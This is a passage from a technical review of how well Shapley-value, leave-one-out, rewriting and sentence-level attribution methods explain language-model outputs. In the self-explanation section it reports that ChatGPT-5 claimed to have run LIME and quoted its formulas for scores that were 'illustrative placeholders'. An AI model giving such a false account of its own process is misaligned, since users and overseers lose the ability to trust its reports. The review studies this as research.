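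Trinh and colleagues then measured whether the model still answered questions correctly, using a different dataset. Their score combined how much of the context's benefit the top passages provide on their own with how much of it disappears without them. TracLLM now did best in seven of nine settings. For the single top passage with Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.61, against 0.38 for ContextCite and 0.16 for TokenShapley. TokenShapley's top passage provided 46% of the benefit on its own, but removing it reduced the benefit by only 6%, presumably because other passages contained similar information.

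The change of dataset may explain part of the new order. Most of the Llama figures are also multiples of one-eighth, so small differences between them mean little.

### Random and leave-one-out rankings at equal cost

Basu and Chakraborty give a precise form to the comparison with random tokens. They first calculate how much of the prediction the top-ranked tokens preserve:

$$\text{share preserved}=\frac{s(\text{top tokens})-s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full})-s(\text{empty})}$$

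In their example, a film review has a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text has 0.50. Keeping only the two top-ranked words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", gives 0.72, so they preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the increase over the empty text. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random pairs of words. If the top-ranked pair beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

Beating 46 of 50 comparison sets on a single prompt is weak evidence. If the other four sets do at least as well, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. Repeating the test on many prompts would give firmer evidence.

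With deletion, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and attribution method. Basu and Chakraborty call such rankings "anti-faithful", but 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, so most of these rankings were only slightly worse than random.

Comparing with random tokens is too weak a test for a method that needs as many model calls as Shapley sampling. For a 300-token prompt, leave-one-out takes 300 calls, while Shapley sampling with 100 joining orders takes 30,000. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of calls. If the model samples its answers, leave-one-out can use 30,000 calls to average 100 answers for each removed token. If the score is the same on every run, the extra calls can test pairs of top tokens for repetition and negation.

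Shapley attribution fails this check if it doesn't beat leave-one-out on a test that favours neither method. The main advantage of Shapley attribution should appear in prompts that repeat important facts, so the comparison should include some.

### Rewriting tokens instead of deleting them

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh designed a test that keeps the text fluent. It uses a second language model, the editor, which they trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test works as follows:

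1. The attribution method ranks the tokens by how strongly they favour the model's chosen label over its second choice.
2. The test masks the top 10% of tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps with words meant to fit the second label.
4. If the model's label doesn't flip, the test masks another 10% and tries again, stopping at 50%.

A better attribution should need fewer changes. The reported figure is the average share of tokens masked, with texts whose prediction never flips counted as 50%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested attributions for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open model. They fine-tuned one version for each dataset and used a general instruction-tuned version as released. Each test used 200 texts and three editors. The table shows the range across editors for SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences.

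| Ranking | Fine-tuned: tokens masked | Fine-tuned: labels flipped | Instruction-tuned: tokens masked | Instruction-tuned: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 32.2–34.8% | 63.5–72.5% | 40.3–42.0% | 31.0–34.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 33.4–36.6% | 47.5–56.5% | 40.8–41.5% | 26.5–32.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.7–45.8% | 17.5–23.5% | 44.0–45.4% | 23.0–24.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1–45.9% | 17.5–22.5% | 43.5–44.0% | 21.5–28.0% |
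| Random | 44.3–46.0% | 18.5–23.5% | 44.3–44.8% | 18.5–23.0% |

For the fine-tuned model, KernelSHAP was no better than random selection. Leave-one-out and gradient norm, which measures the overall size of a token's gradient, both did much better. KernelSHAP also did not beat random selection on the other two datasets, IMDB (longer film reviews) and AG News (news topics).

The differences were smaller for the instruction-tuned model. KernelSHAP was slightly better than random selection on SST-2 and 1.7 to 3.2 points better on IMDB. On AG News, no method was consistently better than random selection.

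The share of tokens masked mostly reflects how often the label flipped. With one editor, gradient norm flipped 67.5% of the fine-tuned model's labels and KernelSHAP flipped 22%. Since texts that never flip count as 50%, the successful edits must have masked about 26% of tokens on average for gradient norm and 23% for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP's successful edits needed no more masking than gradient norm's, perhaps because only the easiest texts flipped.

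### Why fluent rewriting matters

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how often each way of changing the text produced abnormal inputs. They called an input abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the results on SST-2 for the tokens that KernelSHAP ranked highest, averaged over the five masking levels.

| Change to the top tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
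|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with Pythia-1.4B | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Rewriting with Pythia-2.8B | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Rewriting with GPT-J-6B | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Hiding from attention | 0.0% | 74.1% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that fine-tuning for one task can make a model less sensitive to odd wording. The low figures for the fine-tuned model therefore don't mean that the damaged text was normal. For the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what most people use, only rewriting kept the text reasonably normal.

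Deletion also affects attribution methods unequally. Removing the tokens that gradient norm ranked highest made 19.9% of the inputs abnormal, compared with 81.4% for KernelSHAP. A deletion test could therefore score KernelSHAP higher because removing the tokens it ranks highest breaks the sentence.

For the instruction-tuned model, the best attribution methods were largely the same across the three editors, but not across the other ways of changing the text. This supports the rewriting test, but the test has limits. The editor may flip the label through a shortcut, such as adding one strongly negative word, regardless of which tokens it replaces. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification, and rewriting long texts takes a lot of computation.

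### How many samples KernelSHAP had

KernelSHAP may have done poorly because it used too few altered inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it through Captum but don't state how many. The documentation page for Captum's *KernelShap* gives a default of 25 in the function's definition and 50 in the text below it, while the source code has 25.

If they kept the default budget, a result close to random selection is unsurprising, because Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's rankings at that budget were nearly unrelated from run to run. Integrated Gradients also did poorly, but it used only five steps to approximate the path from the baseline to the input.

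The result is therefore strong evidence against KernelSHAP as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it, but weak evidence against accurate Shapley values. It still matters to anyone who can make only a few model calls, because leave-one-out did much better and, for a 25-token sentence, needs about as many calls as KernelSHAP's default. Repeating the test with increasing numbers of samples would show whether more accurate Shapley values do as well as leave-one-out.

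### Asking the model to explain itself

An alternative that takes much less computation is to ask the model which words mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such self-explanations with established perturbation methods. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, scoring both individual words and whole fields such as a product's title.

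To measure faithfulness, they removed between 10% and 90% of the top-ranked features and tracked how well the model still matched the records. Lower figures are better because they mean performance fell faster. The perturbation methods scored below 0.1, while self-explanations scored 0.13 to 0.31 for words and 0.15 to 0.32 for fields.

With two of the three prompting styles, Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when people need them most. The perturbation methods were almost equally faithful for right and wrong answers.

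The models also gave unreliable accounts of how they had produced their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and even quoted its formulas, but in some replies it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full algorithm.

This is evidence for perturbation in general, and only indirectly for Shapley values, because neither of the perturbation methods that produced the scores is a Shapley method. LEMON adapts LIME, and CERTA estimates how often changing a value is necessary to flip the prediction. The faithfulness measure is also partly circular, because it removes features to judge methods that work by altering them. Teofili and colleagues also tested proposed edits that should flip the model's answer. CERTA's edits always did, but CERTA searches for edits that flip the answer, so this result is hardly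 independent evidence.

The perturbation methods were accurate, but Teofili and colleagues said they required too much computation to be practical for language models. They therefore combined perturbation with self-explanation in a method called ELLMER, which prompts the model for self-explanations in three different ways, keeps the features that appear most often, and perturbs only those. ELLMER was nearly as faithful as the full perturbation methods with up to a tenth of the computation.

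Applied to Shapley values, the same idea could reduce a 300-token prompt to five players. Computing their exact values would take only 32 model calls, with the other tokens held fixed. But if the self-explanations left out an important token, it would get no score.

### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can support an answer and still get a low score because the model would have given the same answer without it. Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity texts, then asking them questions alongside passages from those texts and from others the models hadn't seen.

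Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives extra weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. None of the four methods produced scores that distinguished the familiar passages from the new ones much better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues treat the change in rankings as a failure, because the passage supports the answer in both cases. That is reasonable if the user wants citations. But if the user wants to know what the output depends on, the score should fall once the model can answer without the passage. Anyone publishing an attribution should therefore never present a low score as proof that a passage is irrelevant or doesn't support the answer.

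### How people read heatmaps

Most readers see token scores as a heatmap and can easily mistake a plausible pattern for a faithful one. Basu and Chakraborty, again using attention and gradients, tested token rankings on e-SNLI, where people had marked the words that justify each label. They found almost no correlation between a ranking's agreement with those words and its win rate against random tokens (below 0.04 in size for all three models tested). This suggests that readers can't judge faithfulness by checking whether the highlighted words make sense.

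The survey by Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured only how faithful explanations seemed. Sarpong and Commey note that tests with experts doing their real work are still rare, although such tests are often the most useful for decisions. One such test could measure whether developers find a planted error in a prompt faster with a heatmap than without one.

The display can mislead even when the scores are accurate. If software rescales each set of attributions so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1, scores from 0.001 to 0.003 produce the same colours as scores from 0.1 to 0.3. Showing only the size of each score hides its sign, so a token that made the answer less likely looks the same as one that made it more likely. A display can avoid these problems by using a colour scale with fixed limits, printing the total change in the model's score next to it, and using separate colours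 for positive and negative scores.

### What a published attribution should report

Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for attribution studies but do not present it as an agreed standard. The table adapts it to token-level Shapley attribution.

| Item | What to report for a prompt |
|---|---|
| Model and score | Model version, full prompt, answer, and the exact score |
| Players and display | How the tokeniser split the text, any grouping, and any rescaling or clipping |
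| Baseline | The empty or neutral prompt and its score |
| Removal rule | What replaces an absent token |
| Sampling | The estimator and the number of coalitions or joining orders |
| Axioms | Which ones hold, for example whether the values add up when answers are random |
| Uncertainty | Random seeds, standard errors and agreement between runs |
| Sanity check | Whether the ranking changes when the model's weights are random |
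| Faithfulness and stability | Results against random and leave-one-out rankings, under at least two removal rules |
| Known weaknesses | Repeated facts, negations or other features of the prompt that could distort the scores |

The sanity check is meant to catch scores that depend on the text but not on what the model has learned, like the fill-in scores for "hot air balloons". It requires access to the weights, so someone who uses a model through an API should state that they could not run it.

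Before reporting that two attribution methods disagree, researchers should check that both measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that the methods explain the same output and use the same units, then comparing their removal rules and baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling error against a run with a larger budget. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Under this procedure, KernelSHAP would have to be rerun with more samples before its result in the rewriting test could support a conclusion about Shapley values.

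Authors can also publish the score of every coalition they sampled. For 100 joining orders of a 300-token prompt, that is about 30,000 scores, each listed with the tokens in its coalition. Readers could then recompute the standard errors, try another estimator or look for interactions without calling the model again.

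## Attributing to sentences, clauses or code blocks instead

The Shapley formula also works when the players are sentences, clauses or blocks of code instead of tokens, each present or absent as a whole. A prompt of 200 tokens has too many coalitions to score, but the same prompt divided into eight units has only 256. At half a second per call, a user can score all of them in about two minutes and get exact Shapley values.

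Grouping also does less damage to the text. When each token is a player, a 20-token sentence is complete in one coalition out of 21. When the whole sentence is one player, it is complete in half of the coalitions and absent from the rest, so the model never receives a fragment of it. Grouping also gives words that modify each other a single score. In the sentiment example, "not" and "good" had separate values of −0.85 and +0.15, which made "good" look favourable. As one player, "not good" gets −0.7, the score the model gives the phrase.

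Prompts with many units still need sampling, but less than they would with tokens. Suppose a 300-token prompt has 15 sentences and, as before, the score jumps once in each joining order, with every player equally likely to cause the jump. After 100 orders, the standard error is 173% of the mean share if the players are tokens and 37% if they are sentences. Those 100 orders take about 30,000 model calls with tokens and 1,400 with sentences.

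### FeatureSHAP

Vitale and colleagues built FeatureSHAP, a version of TokenSHAP for programmers. It assigns Shapley values to "features", such as one requirement in a request for code or one block of a program.

The first part of the software, the splitter, divides the prompt into features. For a request in ordinary language, GPT-4.1-mini copies out the segments word for word, and the software checks that they add up to the original text. For source code, a parser separates the function's declaration from each of its top-level statements. The second part deletes features, and the third compares the model's new output with the original. It uses BERTScore for written summaries and CodeBLEU for programs, which compares wording, syntax and data flow. Vitale and colleagues rejected a pass-or-fail test of the generated program because the original and new programs may both fail, which would hide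 any difference between them.

A language model may split the same prompt differently each time. When one was run ten times on each of 1,140 programming tasks, an average of 86% of the runs produced the task's most common split. At least half of the tasks got the same split every time, but for the least stable task the most common split appeared in only two of the ten runs. Measured against one researcher's manual splits, the model had an error rate of 12%, compared with 26% for a simple rule that cuts at the end of each sentence.

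They then compared how long FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP took and how much they cost on 400 prompts for each of two tasks, writing code and summarising it. The table shows averages per prompt. The times for writing code and all the prices are for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the times for summarising are ranges across four models.

| Task | Measure | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Altered prompts | 7 | 142 |
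| Writing code | Time | 15 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Writing code | Price | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| Summarising code | Altered prompts | 5 | More than 120 |
| Summarising code | Time | 1.5–3.4 seconds | 9–28 seconds |
| Summarising code | Price | Less than $0.0002 | $0.005 |

For writing code, the time falls much less than the number of altered prompts, partly because the time includes the extra call that splits the prompt.

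The experiments behind these figures almost certainly compare leave-one-out over features with leave-one-out over tokens, not full Shapley values. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0, which they describe as using only the essential combinations. In TokenSHAP, this setting leaves only the prompts that each lack one player. The counts fit this reading, since seven features would give seven altered prompts and 142 tokens would give 142. Exact Shapley values for 142 tokens would be impossible to compute, and Vitale and colleagues mention exact values only to explain why they left out prompts with more than 12 features.

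The full calculation would still be practical. Seven features have 128 coalitions, so computing their exact Shapley values takes fewer calls than the 142 TokenSHAP makes for single omissions.

### The inserted-text test and the survey

To test accuracy, Vitale and colleagues inserted a nonsensical sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the prompts where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and measured the inserted sentence's share of the total score. When GPT-4.1-nano wrote code, the mean share was 0.029 for FeatureSHAP, 0.102 for TokenSHAP and 0.180 for random scores. FeatureSHAP also had the lowest mean for the other three models and for summaries.

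This result follows partly from how Vitale and colleagues chose the prompts. They selected cases in which omitting the inserted sentence, which restores the original prompt, leaves the output unchanged. The similarity is therefore 1, the highest possible, so no other feature can rank lower. If the software sets the lowest score to zero, as one adaptation of TokenSHAP does, the inserted sentence gets zero. FeatureSHAP's median was zero for every model and both tasks.

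TokenSHAP has no such advantage because it removes one token of the inserted sentence at a time, so the rest of the sentence can still affect the output. Vitale and colleagues also added up the scores of the sentence's tokens, which can turn many tiny scores into a large total. If 142 tokens shared the credit equally, a 20-token sentence would get 0.14 even though no token stood out. Such a sum can also differ from the score the sentence would get as one player, as the examples of dependent tokens showed. The test is good evidence that FeatureSHAP recognises text whose removal changes nothing, but weak evidence that its other scores are more accurate than TokenSHAP's.

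A harder version of the test inserted a feature from another programming task. When GPT-4.1-nano wrote the code, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted text a mean share of 0.025 of the credit, and TokenSHAP gave it 0.107. GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and divided the credit itself, gave it 0.014, which was not significantly different from FeatureSHAP's share. Vitale and colleagues reply that a model can spot a misplaced sentence by reading it, without learning what the other model relied on. This is a fair point, and it also means that a method can do well on this test without measuring what the model relied on.

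They also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, mostly students (18 of them doctoral). Each person rated six FeatureSHAP explanations from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-writing example got only 3 for faithfulness. Some participants said the highlights helped them check whether the model had covered every requirement. One worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but left out the others.

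The survey suggests that programmers find such explanations readable. But participants saw no token-level version, so their ratings don't show that they prefer features to tokens. They also judged whether the highlights matched their own view of what mattered, which doesn't show whether the highlights matched what the model relied on.

### From sentences to phrases

MExGen, the method that Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed, starts with large units and divides only the important ones. For a news article, it works as follows:

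1. Score each sentence.
2. Choose the highest-scoring sentences, for example the top quarter.
3. Use a grammar parser to divide these sentences into phrases of at most about ten words.
4. Score the phrases together with the sentences that remain whole.

Suppose an article has 20 sentences of 20 tokens each. Leave-one-out takes 20 calls for the first step. If the five best sentences have four phrases each, the last step has 35 units (20 phrases and the 15 remaining sentences) and takes 35 more calls. That makes 55 calls in total, compared with 400 for leave-one-out over all the tokens. TextGenSHAP also moves from large units to small ones, and both methods can overlook a sentence whose parts have effects that cancel out.

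Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring the units. C-LIME fits a linear model to the scores of altered texts, each missing at most two or three units. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over different combinations of its close neighbours, while keeping the rest of the text. For both methods, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of units. L-SHAP does not compute the full Shapley value and, like a sliding window, it misses repetition between distant sentences.

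They tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked units until 20% of the tokens were gone and measuring how much the output changed. The baseline was PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long texts, which divides the text into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. They gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls as MExGen. The table shows four of the eight combinations of dataset and model. Higher figures are better.

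| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Longer news summaries, Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was Flan-UL2 on the longer summaries, and even there MExGen did better for the top 5% of tokens. The choice of units seems to matter more than the scoring method, since leave-one-out was never far behind the other two. However, the test deletes a small part of the text, which favours methods that also work by deleting small parts.

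MExGen also beat rankings that the models produced themselves. The gap was small for DeepSeek-V3 on the longer summaries, where C-LIME scored 14.1 and the model's own ranking scored 13.5. For Granite 3.3, a much smaller model, MExGen with log-probabilities scored about twice as high as the model's own ranking on one-sentence summaries and more than twice as high on longer ones.

Readers did not clearly prefer finer units. In the survey of 88 practitioners, 56% preferred the mixture of sentences and phrases and 44% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

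### ContextCite's sparse model

Documents with a hundred sentences call for a method that needs fewer calls than there are units. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, achieve this by assuming that most sentences have no effect on the answer. Their method deletes random sets of sentences, with every set equally likely, and measures the probability p of the original answer each time. It then fits

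$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jz_j$$

where d is the number of sentences, z<sub>j</sub> is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The weight w<sub>j</sub> is the sentence's score. The log odds suit a linear model better than the probability itself, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.

When there are fewer measurements than sentences, many sets of weights fit equally well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite found two sentences that mattered using 32 altered texts, about a third as many as leave-one-out would need. The effect of removing both sentences was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the linear model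 described this case well.

They then counted the relevant sentences for news summaries and answers to questions, calling a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of the answer by a factor of at least two. Even long texts usually had few relevant sentences. LASSO therefore predicted the effects of new deletions more accurately than ordinary regression when there were few altered texts to learn from. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens, also on the assumption that the model relies on only a few parts of the text. That assumption is riskier for a summary that draws a little from every paragraph.

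With enough samples and no penalty, ContextCite's scores would be Banzhaf values on the log-odds scale, not Shapley values, because it samples every set of sentences with equal probability. Its linear model cannot represent interactions between sentences, such as when two of them repeat the same fact.

The scores are still useful. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer again using only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest, its accuracy improved on several question-answering benchmarks. This is more independent evidence than a deletion test, because the benchmarks have known correct answers to compare against. ContextCite also identified text that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

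ContextCite can attribute one statement in a long answer by holding the earlier part of the answer fixed. It shows which sentences led the model to write the statement, whether or not they support it. If the model misreads a sentence, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but ContextCite can point to the misread sentence. ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, so it doesn't work directly with an API that returns only text.

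### Words as players, with fewer coalitions

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) keeps single words as players and uses grammar to limit the coalitions. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, usually with the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. A word can join a coalition only after all the words from higher levels are present.

In "Never give a child aspirin", the top word is "give". "Never", "child" and "aspirin" are on the second level, and "a" is on the third because it belongs to "child". SyntaxShap scores "Never" by adding it to five coalitions and averaging the resulting changes with equal weight. The coalitions are the empty prompt, "give", "give child", "give aspirin" and "give child aspirin". An ordinary Shapley value uses 16 coalitions, including odd ones such as "a aspirin".

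Vitale and colleagues describe SyntaxShap as treating a phrase as a single unit, but each word still gets its own score. The scores no longer add up to the total change in the output, and symmetry holds only for words on the same level of the syntax tree. A second version, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the top matter more.

Amara and colleagues tested the method by having models predict the missing last token of short sentences. They kept the highest-scoring half of the words, masked the rest and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens changed. Lower figures are better. The ranges cover three datasets.

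| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.57–0.71 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Replacing one word at a time | 0.59–0.76 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68–0.79 | 0.25–0.28 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.50–0.64 | 0.27–0.36 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.45–0.67 | 0.26–0.43 |

For Mistral, the two grammar-based methods did best, and sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores on all three datasets. For GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the simple method of replacing one word at a time did best. Grammar may help with some models, but two models are too few to show when it does.

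SyntaxShap explains only the next token and needs a parser for ordinary language, so it isn't suited to whole answers or source code. It can also require a lot of computation if many words are on the same level of the parse tree, because it uses every combination of them.

### Financial text with a few chosen phrases

An expert can sometimes choose both the players and their replacements by hand. Chen and Guo (2026) do this in *Shapley in Context* with FinBERT, a version of BERT that labels financial text as positive, neutral or negative. Their score is the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative".

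One example compares "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" with a neutral baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year". Both begin with the same words, so only three phrases can receive credit.

| Phrase | Replacement when absent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| strong | nothing | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 |

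The values add up to 0.98, the difference between the original's score of 0.94 and the baseline's −0.04. Three phrases have only eight coalitions, so sampling is unnecessary. Every altered text is still close to a normal sentence.

Chen and Guo also propose rules that a financial explanation should obey. One is that a phrase's attribution cannot be negative if the phrase never lowers the score compared with its replacement, whatever the other phrases are. Shapley values satisfy this rule because each one is an average of the phrase's effects on the score, and in this case none of those effects is negative. They then turn to a larger case, the risk-factor sections of Form 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

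The rule specifies what the attribution must do if the model behaves sensibly, but it doesn't establish that the model does. If "for this quarter" strongly affected FinBERT's output, a faithful attribution would show that, even though a financial expert would find it strange. The values also depend on the baseline. Replacing "strong" with "weak" instead of leaving it out would measure a different contrast and probably give a higher value.

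### A passage that is enough for the answer

Someone checking an answer may not need scores, only a short passage that leads to the same answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use a language model to extract police officers' names from use-of-force records. One document has 35 pages, and the project covers more than 3,500 cases.

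The BLIP system looks for a small part of the text that reproduces the answer but would no longer do so if anything more were removed. It tests each candidate by giving it to the model, so the passage it returns always reproduces the answer. Simpler methods often failed this test. When GPT-4o picked the lines that supported its own answer, they reproduced it in 65 to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset. The 10% of the text most similar to the question reproduced the answer in 49 to 78% of cases.

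Lin and colleagues report that BLIP costs about as much as asking the original question of the full document. The passage it finds may not be the one the model relied on when it read the whole document, since another passage may contain the same fact, so BLIP can search for several such passages. The journalist has much less to read in any of these passages than in the full document, though none of them proves that the answer is true.

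### Objections to larger units

The scores depend on how the text is divided, much as token scores depend on how the tokeniser splits a word. If an answer requires an instruction and two facts, the instruction gets a third of the credit when all three are separate players and half when the two facts share a sentence. An editor could raise the instruction's score by replacing the full stop between the facts with "and", even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that different splits can give different attributions. Publishing the split lets readers judge the result, and repeating the attribution with a second reasonable split shows whether the main conclusion depends on that choice.

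Removing whole sentences can also leave unnatural text behind. If the first sentence is removed from "Aspirin can harm children. It is safe for most adults," then "It" refers to nothing, or the model may connect it to another medicine in the prompt. Similarly, deleting a function's declaration can leave a block of code with undefined variables. Using more natural replacements does not easily fix this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps left by missing words and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement, such as an empty string.

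A sentence score also cannot single out one date or name. Suppose a contract contains the sentence "The warranty runs for two years from 3 March 2024", and the model gives the wrong expiry date. A high score for the sentence doesn't show whether the model used the duration, the start date or both. Xiao and colleagues therefore argue for token-level attribution when a reader wants evidence for a particular figure.

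The user can get this detail by computing token scores only within the chosen sentence and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Five tokens or short phrases then have only 32 coalitions. Their values add up to the change in the score from adding those parts to the rest of the prompt. If another sentence repeats the start date, that change may be close to zero, so the user should first treat the repeated statements as one player or remove the repetition from the fixed text.

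### Choosing a method

Token-level Shapley values are still reasonable for a prompt of about a dozen tokens, or for a few tokens inside a sentence the user has already chosen. In both cases the user can score every coalition, although deleting tokens can still produce broken text. For a longer prompt, the user can score larger units first and then divide the important ones. In the prompt with 15 sentences, ranking the sentences takes 1,400 calls, and scoring five phrases within the top-ranked sentence adds only 32.

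In the table, "text only" means that the model returns its answer without probabilities. The methods in those rows also work with more access.

| Prompt | Access needed | Detail needed | Suitable method | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12 tokens | Text only | Every token | Exact token-level Shapley values | Up to 4,096 |
| Any length, with the sentence already chosen | Text only | A date, name or figure in that sentence | Exact Shapley values for its relevant tokens, with the rest fixed | 32 for five tokens |
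| Any length | Text only | The effect of one known word | Replacing it with a natural alternative | One, or more if answers vary |
| Several hundred tokens in up to about 12 units | Text only | Clauses, requirements or code blocks | Exact Shapley values for the units | 256 for eight units |
| Several hundred tokens | Text only | A quick ranking of units | Leave-one-out | One per unit |
| A long document | Text only | Phrases within the main sentences | MExGen | Proportional to the number of units |
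| A long document | Log-probabilities | The few sentences behind a statement | ContextCite | 32 in the example with 98 sentences |
| A long document | Text only | A passage that reproduces the answer | BLIP | Varies; total cost close to that of the original question |
| Several hundred tokens | Model weights | A rough ranking of every token | A gradient method, checked by rewriting the top tokens | A few passes, plus the check |
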